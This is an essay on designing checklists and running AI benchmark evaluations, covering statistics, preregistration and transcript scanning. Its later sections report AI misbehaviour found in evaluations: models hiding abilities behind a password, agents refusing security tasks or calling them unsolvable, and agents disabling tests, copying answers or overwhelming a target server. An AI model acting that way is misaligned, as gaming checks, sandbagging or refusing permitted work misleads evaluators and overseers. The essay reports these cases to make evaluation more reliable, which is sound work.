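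The case for involving users in the design comes partly from aviation, where airlines seldom adapted manufacturers' checklists and pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, starts from the related problem that general-purpose checklists may not be specific enough to use. But adapting the list to each team makes the answers harder to compare and lets a team drop the item it finds most awkward.

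The 2020 study is good evidence about what practitioners want from a checklist. It did not test whether the finished checklist made any system fairer. The checklist's designers left that to later pilot studies.

### What counts as an answer

"Yes" is the easiest answer to give to a checklist item and the easiest to give wrongly. Degani and Wiener describe a tired crew who prepared for take-off with the landing speed still set on their instruments. At the speed item, the pilot saw the markers in a normal-looking position and replied "checked and set". The crew discovered the mistake on the runway. Degani and Wiener recommend replying with the actual value, which takes no longer.

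Stating a value isn't enough if the person recites it from memory. Before Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed, the first officer answered the checklist item on wing flaps with the correct setting and indicator light, but the flaps were not extended. Investigators found from the cockpit recording that he had answered in less than a second, which left little time to look. An evaluator who types "temperature 0" into a form because it has always been 0 could make the same mistake. A link to the settings file is better evidence because someone else can open it.

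Madaio and colleagues object to yes/no items for a different reason. People disagree about what fairness requires, and a box to tick gives the impression that following a procedure can guarantee it. Their items instead tell teams to "scrutinize" a dataset or to define their own fairness criteria. Their checklist also has no numerical thresholds, which one participant had warned would be easy to game. But it is hard for a reviewer to rule that a team has failed to scrutinize something. Open-ended items therefore suit decisions such as what construct to measure, while items about what a team did with its data need answers that someone can check.

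Requiring a justification beside each yes or no can expose a weak answer. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) published a checklist for benchmark developers in *BetterBench* and filled it in for their own project. They answered "yes" to the item on whether the code has an automatic build check, explaining that they would include one when they released the code. They answered "not applicable" to the item on whether a script exists to replicate the results, again because the code would come later. Neither was available yet, so "no" would have been the accurate answer to both, which readers can see only because the form required a reason.

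### Rewriting a vague item

Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 200 questions and reports only the highest score. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 75%, each score has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores would on average be about 5.7 points too high. The actual excess would be smaller because the prompts tend to fail on the same questions, but the reported score would still be too high.

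A designer who wants to prevent this might first write:

> Did you take care not to overfit the prompt to the test items? Yes / No

Almost everyone will answer "yes", many of them sincerely. The item doesn't define overfitting, specify any evidence or indicate when to answer, and a reviewer who doubts the answer has nothing to examine. A better version would be:

Before the first scored run, the person running the evaluation submits the number of prompts and settings tried, the IDs of all test items used to choose between them, the IDs of all test items that will count towards the reported score, and a dated copy of the final prompt. A second person checks that no ID is in both lists and that the final prompt is dated before the first scored run. If the lists overlap, the report excludes the shared items from the score.

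The reviewer can now compare two lists and two dates without judging how careful anyone was. The team also has to answer early enough to set some questions aside. If it tunes on 50 of the 200 questions and reports on the other 150, it removes the bias and raises the standard error only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.5 points.

The rewritten item borrows from REFORMS, which requires authors to report the range of settings they tried and how they chose the best. The item still has gaps. Two questions can have different IDs but be the same problem with the names changed, so a separate item should cover near-duplicates. A team would also pass if it tried some prompts outside its logging system and left them out of the form.

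### Outside scoring and agreement between raters

Authors who score their own work know what they did, but they have a reason to present it well. Outside raters have less reason to be generous, but they can usually see only what the authors published. BetterBench and HOW2BENCH both use outside raters. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced HOW2BENCH, a checklist for benchmarks that test models on computer code, and surveyed code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025.

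| | BetterBench | HOW2BENCH |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 46 | 55 |
| Benchmarks assessed | 24 | 672 on selected attributes, 30 of them on the whole list |
| Possible ratings | 0, 5, 10 or 15 points | Present or not mentioned, in the survey of 672 |
| Raters | At least two per benchmark, working separately before agreeing a score | Two per benchmark, with two more for unresolved conflicts |
| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | None given with the method | 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the attribute |

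Reuel and colleagues piloted their rubric properly. Three of them scored the same benchmark, found where they had read the criteria differently and rewrote the scoring guide. The raters reached a consensus on all 24 benchmarks without needing a third person to decide. But this doesn't show how often they disagreed at first, which anyone else who wants to use the rubric needs to know.

Part of the scoring guide is open to disagreement. The criterion on whether a benchmark defines the ability it tests gives 10 points to a benchmark that mentions the ability without defining it, but only 5 to one that also acknowledges the need for a definition. Taken literally, this penalises the more candid developers, and a rater could reasonably refuse to apply it that way.

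Cao and colleagues' kappa values are high, partly because their raters had an easier question to answer. For each attribute, such as checking for duplicates, the raters looked for a passage in the paper that mentioned it and copied that passage into a shared sheet. This procedure works well for finding out what papers disclose, but it can't distinguish a thorough manual check from a hasty one, and it counts developers who checked their data without writing about it as not having checked. The finding that about 46% of the benchmarks had no quality check therefore shows only that their papers didn't report one. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of benchmarks, which it gives as 672 in most places and 572 in others, and it calculates the share that use Python from the smaller number.

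A designer can also calculate kappa for a single item. The formula is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers apply the vague item about overfitting to 20 reports. Each answers "yes" for 16 reports, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who each said "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is therefore only 0.38, so the designer should rewrite the item or its instructions. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the answers right, since the same misleading sentence can lead both reviewers to the same wrong answer.

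BetterBench gives every criterion equal weight, so within its usability score, naming a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the score by meeting the easy criteria first. They reply that a benchmark with only the easy improvements is still better than one with none. That is true, but a buyer who compares total scores could still choose the wrong benchmark.

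BetterBench does not assess construct validity, which its designers say would require experts in each subject. A benchmark with clear documentation and working code could score well even if its answer key were wrong. Finding such errors requires checking the tasks and graders themselves, which Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is designed to do.

### Long lists and ritual answers

The main objection to checklists is that they grow until people stop reading them. Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose planes twice landed with flight attendants still standing in the aisle, because an automatic sign had failed to prompt them to sit down. A government inspector had the airline switch the sign by hand and add this step to the pilots' landing checklist. Each addition looks reasonable, and lawyers always favour including a doubtful item. But eventually the list becomes what Degani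 and Wiener call a "dumping site", and pilots take all of it less seriously.

Airlines disagreed widely about how long a checklist should be. For the same model of aircraft and the same phase, from starting the engines to just before take-off, one airline's checklist had 13 items and another's had 50. A long list covers more errors if people use it properly, but they are more likely to use a short one properly. Another airline's list for short and medium flights had 81 items, and its pilots worried about poor discipline in using it. Crews on long flights, who ran the checklist only once or twice a day, minded length less. By the same logic, a team creating a new benchmark can manage 55 items once, while a team that evaluates a new version of a model every week needs a much shorter list.

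People may answer even a short checklist by rote. Pilots described running through the checklist in a "sing-song", answering from memory. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study had seen the same problem in software security, where people ticked every box and assumed they were safe.

If a checklist is too long, its designers can cut items or at least rank them. Kapoor and colleagues cut items from theirs during drafting, and Cao and colleagues mark each criterion as highly important, important or optional. Asking people which items matter doesn't help much in deciding what to cut. In Cao and colleagues' survey of 49 researchers, more than 80% considered 47 of the 55 criteria important. A pilot that records which items change what people do would be more informative.

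Another reply is to let software fill in the facts. Boeing's own checklist for the aircraft with the 13-item and 50-item lists leaves out anything the onboard computer monitors. Evaluation software can similarly record the model version, temperature, prompt and date of every run, which saves time and prevents people from answering from memory. But automation can fail. On Delta 1141, and on a Northwest Airlines flight that crashed in similar circumstances, the system meant to warn the crew about the flaps did not work. Software also cannot decide whether 200 questions represent the ability a developer wants to make a claim about.

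Links to evidence make perfunctory answers harder to give, but they also make honest answers slower to write, so it makes sense to require them mainly where an error would invalidate the score. None of these remedies gives researchers more time, and Cao and colleagues found that researchers often knew they should repeat their experiments but didn't because of deadlines and other constraints. A checklist helps people who forget a step or never knew about it, but it may add to the problem for those who are short of time, especially since REFORMS comes on top of whatever a field already requires.

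Revising a checklist can keep it short, but revisions have to be infrequent. One commuter airline changed its checklist for a newly acquired aircraft seven times in about five months, and crash investigators suspected that this had confused the crews. Designers could collect proposed changes and make them together, removing items that never reveal a problem. An item such as the one on overlapping test questions should stay, however, because it may reveal nothing for a year and then catch a problem that would have invalidated the whole result.

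## Planning an evaluation

An evaluator can easily drop a bad question or enlarge the test before the first run, but doing so after the scores are in requires another run and may look like tampering. Two official documents describe what to decide beforehand. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The second is the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

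NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. The Network's guidance refers readers to the draft for detail at nearly every step. The two documents agree closely, but that agreement isn't independent support for either, because NIST hosted the December 2025 meeting where Network members worked out their first points of consensus. NIST (2026) described the outcome as reflecting many of its own efforts. Both documents are voluntary and draw on the experience of the institutes behind them. The Network reports no trial of whether evaluators who follow its procedure make fewer errors.

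NIST's document has a part on analysing and reporting results. The Network's document is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it does not cover interpreting results, building new benchmarks or most agent testing.

### The objective and the construct

Suppose a tax office uses a language model to answer taxpayers' questions, and hires an outside evaluator to find out whether a newer, more expensive model would do better. The evaluator first writes down what the evaluation is for. Otherwise, the evaluator may test something other than what the office wanted to know, and people will still interpret the result as an answer to the office's question.

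*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises a practical way to state an objective from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation. The evaluator should establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. For example, the tax office might decide to switch if the new model answers at least five more questions in every hundred correctly. If no result could persuade it to switch, the evaluation isn't worth paying for.

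The objective also determines which score to use. In an example from the Network's guidance, a company screening job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out weak ones. A single accuracy figure would not suit either aim well.

The next step is to define the construct, which in this case might be "applying current income-tax rules to a written question". The definition should state what it excludes, such as company tax or the politeness of the reply. This helps prevent the score from reflecting other abilities, such as arithmetic, which many tax questions require, as GSM8K questions do.

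In their checklist, Bean and colleagues tell benchmark designers to measure such components separately. The Network reuses several of the checklist's items almost word for word but relaxes this one, also allowing evaluators to measure the components together if this doesn't confound the result. That is more realistic for someone using an existing benchmark, but evaluators have to judge for themselves what counts as confounding.

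### What 445 benchmarks left out

The checklist came out of a review of how researchers build benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445. They recorded how each article defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

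Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of articles had a widely agreed definition. The choice of items was often weaker. In 12.3% of articles, all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0%, some did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. Only 32.4% compared models with people.

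Convenient test questions can mislead even when the answer key is correct. AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it solves problems with larger numbers.

The resulting checklist has 27 items in eight groups.

| Group | Items | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 3 | Readers take the same score to mean different things |
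| Measure only the phenomenon | 3 | Models lose points over format or side skills |
| Build a representative dataset | 3 | The items reflect what was easy to collect |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 4 | A new benchmark inherits an old one's faults |
| Prepare for contamination | 3 | Models answer from memory |
| Compare models statistically | 4 | A chance difference passes for a real one |
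| Analyse errors | 3 | Failures have nothing to do with the construct |
| Justify construct validity | 4 | The claim is wider than the test |

When the reviewers applied it to GSM8K, they found that the benchmark's creators had not reported any analysis of model errors. They also recommended adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a model's training data includes the benchmark.

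The review is good evidence of what benchmark authors put in their papers but weaker evidence for the checklist, because the recommendations came from expert judgement about the gaps. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that satisfy more checklist items predict real performance better. The language model that screened articles also made mistakes on a trial sample of 50, so the review may have missed some relevant ones.

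### Choosing and inspecting the items

The tax office's evaluator now has to find suitable questions. The Network's guidance recommends surveying public benchmarks, recording what each is meant to measure and, where possible, reading the items by hand. Reading them catches errors in the answer keys. A set of tax questions from two years ago, for instance, will contain answers that became wrong when the rates changed.

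The evaluator should also check the benchmark's difficulty. If the current model already scores 97%, the new one can't beat it by five points. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

Contamination is harder to rule out, since both models may have seen a public benchmark in training. One defence is to keep the questions private. NIST began a voluntary programme in summer 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

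Suppose the evaluator chooses 200 sound questions, a convenience sample, from a professional exam for tax advisers. Taxpayers write longer, vaguer questions and leave out facts that matter, so the exam may overstate how well both models would answer them. Questions from the tax office's inbox would be better, but using them would require building a new evaluation, which the Network's guidance doesn't cover. NIST (2026) announced a framework in August for assessments tailored to specific applications, which may suit this case better.

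### Writing the protocol

The protocol fixes the items, prompt, settings and scoring rule so that evaluators don't mistake accidental differences in procedure for differences between models.

The Network's guidance requires the same scoring rules and graders for every model but allows prompts to vary. An evaluator who wants to know what a particular prompt does should use the same wording for every model. The tax office wants to know what each model can do for it and would adjust the prompt for whichever model it bought, so it should test each model with a prompt that suits that model.

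Some tax answers run to several sentences, so another model might grade them. The evaluator should then compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. The Network also warns that automatic grading tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. In the tax example, they might favour questions whose answer is a single figure over questions about whether someone qualifies for an exemption.

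The protocol should also state how many times each model will attempt each question and how to combine the attempts, since answers can vary even at temperature zero. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, then over five attempts it has a 99% chance of getting at least one right, a 68% chance of getting most right, and an 8% chance of getting all five right. For a taxpayer who asks once, the relevant figure is 60%.

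Repeated attempts and human grading cost money. Network members haven't agreed on what an evaluator with a small budget should prioritize. INESIA advises starting with light tests and going deeper only if they show something worth pursuing.

### Elicitation and the three-way split

The tax office has spent a year improving the prompt for its current model and no time on a prompt for the new model. If the evaluator used the current prompt for both, the new model would probably look worse than it is. Elicitation, such as improving the new model's prompt, addresses this error. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. It calls for a baseline, a pilot study and a record of both failed and successful attempts.

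To keep this tuning from inflating the score, the Network's guidance recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which serves as the held-out set.

The tax evaluator could put 4 questions in the first set, 146 in the second and 50 in the third.

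The exploratory set is too small to check whether results are broadly consistent with published scores. The guidance suggests using it for this check, in case the company hosting the model is running a degraded version. But with one attempt at each of four questions, a model can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The tuning set is large enough to make the check useful.

A held-out set also needs a rule for handling failures during the final run. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, separates spurious failures from real ones. The evaluator can fix a dropped connection and run the question again. But if the model misreads a tax rule, the failure counts even if the evaluator can see how a better prompt would have prevented it, because prompts should be fixed during tuning.

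Prompting doesn't always bring out what a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* tested models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Other prompts could recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only further training revealed what the most resistant models could do. Researchers created this concealment for the experiment, and a tax office evaluating a model has little reason to suspect it. But an evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can't rely on a low score from prompting alone.

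### How many items a claim needs

A small held-out set protects the score from tuning but makes it less precise. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) shows how much. For 70% on all 200 tax questions:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.0324, and 1.96 × 0.0324 = 0.064

The score is uncertain by about 6.4 points either way. If the evaluator holds out only 50 questions, the uncertainty grows to about 12.7 points either way, and the interval runs from 57% to 83%.

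The Network's guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes in a footnote that the absolute sizes matter more. An evaluator with 2,000 questions doesn't need to tune on 1,500 of them. Reversing the proportions may make sense for a small benchmark. Tuning on 50 of the tax questions and holding out 146 would reduce the uncertainty to 7.4 points but make the choice of prompt less reliable.

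How to weigh thorough tuning against precision depends on the objective. AISI developed its protocol partly to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, and for that purpose thorough tuning is worth some loss of precision. The tax office needs precision more because it is comparing two products.

Comparing two models takes more items than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. The evaluator can calculate the number in advance with a power analysis. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. To detect a difference between 70% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level, when each model answers its own separate sample of questions, each model needs about

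7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 items

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the target power. With 200 questions per model, the power would be only about 20%. The tax office would probably conclude that the new model was no better, even if it was better by exactly the margin that would justify buying it.

#### Why paired items need fewer

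Evaluators can compare two models much more reliably by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. If each model gets a separate sample, one may by chance receive more of the questions that are hard for every model. Among shared questions, only those on which the models' results differ help to show which model is better.

Suppose the new model alone is right on 10% of the questions and the old model alone on 5%. The difference is still five points, but the variance of the difference per question falls from about 0.40 to 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The required number becomes

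7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 460 items

Both models answer the same 460 questions, instead of 1,250 each. If they disagreed on only 10% of the questions, about 300 would be enough. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 40%, and using the same questions for both would not reduce the number needed.

Even with pairing, a test using the tax office's 200 questions would have a power of only about 45%. The evaluator can find more questions, look for a larger difference or tell the office that this test probably can't settle the matter. It is much better to discover this before the run.

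### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

The simple formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) examines when that is appropriate. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on this exact set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions the set could have included.

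The two can be far apart. Suppose that, of the 200 tax questions, the model always gets 60% right, always gets 20% wrong and gets the remaining 20% right half the time, for an average of 70%. If the evaluator ran the same questions again, only the results for the last group could change, so the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy is 3.1 points either way. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is still 6.4 points, because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

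Running every question five times narrows the first figure to 1.4 points but the second only to 5.7. Even unlimited repetition would leave the second at about 5.5. The tax office needs generalized accuracy because it cares about questions that taxpayers haven't asked yet, so adding questions would help it more than repeating them.

The document also tests generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In the simplest version, each language model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Fitting such a model to many language models' answers at once uses information that a plain average discards. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks, including the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work,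 shows that this method gave similar scores to the alternatives, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

The fitted difficulties can also help evaluators inspect items, since a question that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right is worth checking. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for models. The labels may be unreliable, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

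Models can get the same average score on two sets of questions but fail in different ways. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied more from one question to another, but were more consistent when the models repeated the same question.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. They also apply only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. If taxpayers' questions differ from exam questions, a mixed model's estimate will be precise but apply only to exam questions.

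### Fixing the analysis in advance

Suppose the evaluator has five reasonable ways of scoring the tax answers, for example with or without partial credit, and the two models are equally good. If each method has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck, and the methods are independent, at least one will show a difference 23% of the time. Results from real scoring methods are correlated, so the risk is lower, but still above 5%. Someone who chooses the method after seeing the results can easily pick one that shows a difference by luck, even without meaning to cheat.

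Preregistration prevents this by fixing the plan before the data arrive. The Network's guidance describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator starts to set up the model for testing. Drafting the report first is useful because it exposes tables that nobody knows how to fill in. The guidance calls preregistration best practice, but defines it only in the glossary and gives it no step of its own in the procedure.

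For the tax office, a short plan would be enough:

> The main result is the difference between the two models in the share of held-out questions answered correctly. We will give each model one attempt per question and report a 95% interval for the difference, based on paired answers. We will rerun a question only if the connection fails. We will recommend the new model only if it leads by at least five points and the interval excludes zero. We will label any other analysis as exploratory.

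The evaluator can still investigate surprises and look for cheating in the transcripts, but the plan keeps those findings separate from the test the office agreed to.

Preregistration is easier to fake here than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, whereas an evaluator can run 200 questions in minutes, look at the scores, and then write a plan and present it as written in advance. The Network's timing works well for an unreleased model, because the developer knows when it granted access, but a public model has no such date. The definition also doesn't require evaluators to publish the plan or file it with anyone. The tax office could improve on this by supplying the held-out questions itself, and only after it has received the signed plan.

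### Comments on the NIST draft

Princeton researchers argued in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the NIST draft focuses too much on accuracy. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which each agent attempted every task five times. They described some agents that succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next under the same conditions, and others that fail when someone rewords the request.

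Two models might both score 70%, one because it always fails on questions about inheritance and the other because it fails unpredictably on 30% of all questions. A tax office could work around the first model's failures by sending inheritance questions to staff, but it couldn't do the same for the second. The comment recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

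The argument is convincing for agents that act without supervision. The accompanying finding, that reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose, covers models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The Princeton University researchers also found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark distorted their measurements. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. When they used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures. Inspecting the items first is therefore more important when an evaluation measures reliability.

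The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) describes applying NIST's draft guidance to language models that recommend homes to buyers in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which sets out the concerns of a group of 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations. The risk was that a model might steer buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. NFHA concluded that the most important choices come at the start, when the evaluator decides what to measure. An evaluator who follows every later step perfectly will still miss discrimination if the objective doesn't include it.

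The letter asks NIST to include tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact in evaluations for areas such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means different answers to otherwise identical requests from people of different races or other protected groups. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes between groups. An evaluator can test for disparate treatment with a paired design, sending each request twice, changing only the detail that indicates the person's race, and comparing the replies.

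Some of the letter's wording doesn't suit NIST's document, which is voluntary guidance and can't "require" anything. The letter's practical observations are easier to adopt. Manual checks of the housing data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The evaluation also used another company's model as a grader, and would have broken if that company had withdrawn the model.

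NIST does not appear to have responded to either comment, and said in January that it didn't plan to publish the feedback it received. The Network's guidance, published four months after the comment period closed, recommends several attempts per question and refers readers who test agents to the Princeton group's research. It does not take up the civil-rights proposals. It also excludes evaluations of how models tend to behave, which would include a test for racial steering.

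NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers another area that the Network left out. Uplift is the extent to which a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. The draft opened for comment on 24 November 2026, and comments are due by 22 February 2027.

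## Running an evaluation and checking its record

Even in a carefully planned evaluation, the model may receive a garbled prompt, lose its connection or find the answers online. These faults usually show up in the transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did during the test. An evaluator who reads the transcripts before publishing can keep them from distorting the score.

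### Starting small and recording the settings

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with short runs on part of the data. The tax office's evaluator might run ten questions from the tuning set, then check that the model receives each question in full and that the program saves the full reply. If the program cuts long answers short, a run of ten questions will probably show it as well as a run of 200, at a twentieth of the cost.

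The evaluator also numbers each version of the code, so that anyone can trace a score to the version that produced it. In the scheme the Network describes, a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 marks a significant redesign, and a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 marks a bug fix. Scores from before and after a bug fix may not be comparable, because correcting how the grader reads "£1,200" could change more marks than adding a few questions would.

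The evaluator records the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts and the settings along with the transcripts, which should include those of any model used as a grader. Each run also needs a label stating its purpose, or someone may later mistake a lucky tuning run for the final result. Evaluators can easily use different settings for the same benchmark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, had been running SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI discovered this by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a clear preference.

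Comparing results with published scores can reveal that the host is serving a degraded model, such as a compressed copy or one that receives prompts in the wrong format. If a developer reports 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and the evaluator gets 62%, the evaluator should investigate the host and the settings, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than nine points. An evaluator whose test has no published score, such as a private set of tax questions, can first run a public benchmark through the same host.

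### Choosing which transcripts to read

The Network tells evaluators to read failed runs and anomalous outputs in particular. Failures can come from misread instructions, formatting errors or quiet refusals. But a model that cheats successfully will pass, so evaluators need to read successful runs too.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a broader selection in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a joint paper by AISI, CAISI and five other organisations. Their selection includes tasks on which a model's results varied between attempts, runs that nearly hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

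Their seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the transcripts, explore them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. They illustrate the steps with an unexpectedly low result on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag. Some transcripts showed that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The score therefore partly measured willingness, which an evaluator interested in skill would want to separate out.

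### Building a scanner and checking it

A scanner is a program that searches transcripts for a pattern. Dubois and colleagues first tried one that looked for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but models refused in too many ways for a word search to work.

They then gave a language model the whole transcript and asked it to choose one of four defined categories, from "no refusal" to persistent refusal, and cite the messages that supported its choice. With early versions of the instructions, the model sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers made the instructions clearer. They also widened one definition after noticing that some agents avoided the work by declaring the puzzle unsolvable.

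CAISI built its own scanner to look for cheating. It started with deliberately oversensitive versions, because reviewers could discard false alarms but would never see a case that the scanner missed. Giving the scanner the intended solution to each task made it much more reliable, and combining the verdicts of several models reduced occasional errors.

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's results, and then compare their labels with those results. The sample must include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, because any cases it missed will be among them. Dubois and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy across the four categories on 400 samples. They report an F1 score of 0.998 for the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases that the scanner finds,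 and a perfect score is 1.

This is less conclusive than it looks. One researcher supplied the labels. After seeing the results, the team changed a definition and checked the new version against the same labels, which repeats the mistake of tuning and testing on the same items. The paper also advises validating again whenever the model changes, but it names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

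### What a scanner's error rates imply

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts and the agent cheated in 20 of them. The scanner misses 10% of those 20 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The scanner has saved a lot of reading, since people need to check 47 transcripts instead of 1,000. But only 38% of its flags are right, and an evaluator who reported the raw flag rate of 4.7% would more than double the true rate of 2%. Knowing the two error rates allows a correction:

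true rate ≈ (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.047 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 0.02

When cheating is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 4%, the same 47 flags would imply a true cheating rate of only 0.8%.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating on a balanced sample. This estimates both error rates efficiently, but it overstates how often flags will be correct in use. With 100 cheating and 100 honest transcripts, this scanner would raise 93 flags, 90 of them (97%) correct.

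Misses are harder to measure. If people had labelled only 20 cheating transcripts and the scanner missed two, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 3% to 30%. If people read 100 of the 953 unflagged transcripts and found no cheating, there could still be up to about 28 cases among the 953, more than the scanner caught.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting a database, where a few confirmed cases are enough to cause concern and the priority is to avoid misses. An evaluator who wants to know whether some behaviour makes success more likely has to control both misses and false positives.

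They also answer the objection that a scanner is just another model that needs evaluating. They argue that finding one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out thousands of steps coherently. That seems right for behaviour with visible signs, such as searching for the answer key. For subtler behaviour, the argument depends on how well people themselves can label the transcripts.

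### Cheating and its effect on scores

NIST defines cheating as an agent exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. The definition doesn't require bad intent or a broken rule, because the score is misleading either way. CAISI, which is part of NIST, searched its past evaluation transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful case.

| Benchmark | What CAISI searched | Runs passed by cheating |
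|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 tasks, five models, one run each | 7 (0.3%) |
| Cybench | 40 tasks, varying numbers of runs | 4 (0.3%) |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | 15 tasks, varying numbers of runs | 4.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from newer versions of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks by disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests. Those five passes raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point, although cheating barely changed the average for all five models. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a specified security flaw, several models overwhelmed the target server instead. CAISI does not report the total number of runs or any corrected scores, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the scanner may have missed cases.

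Other evaluators found larger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI blocked agents' access to a site that hosted many benchmarks, and their performance fell by about 15%.

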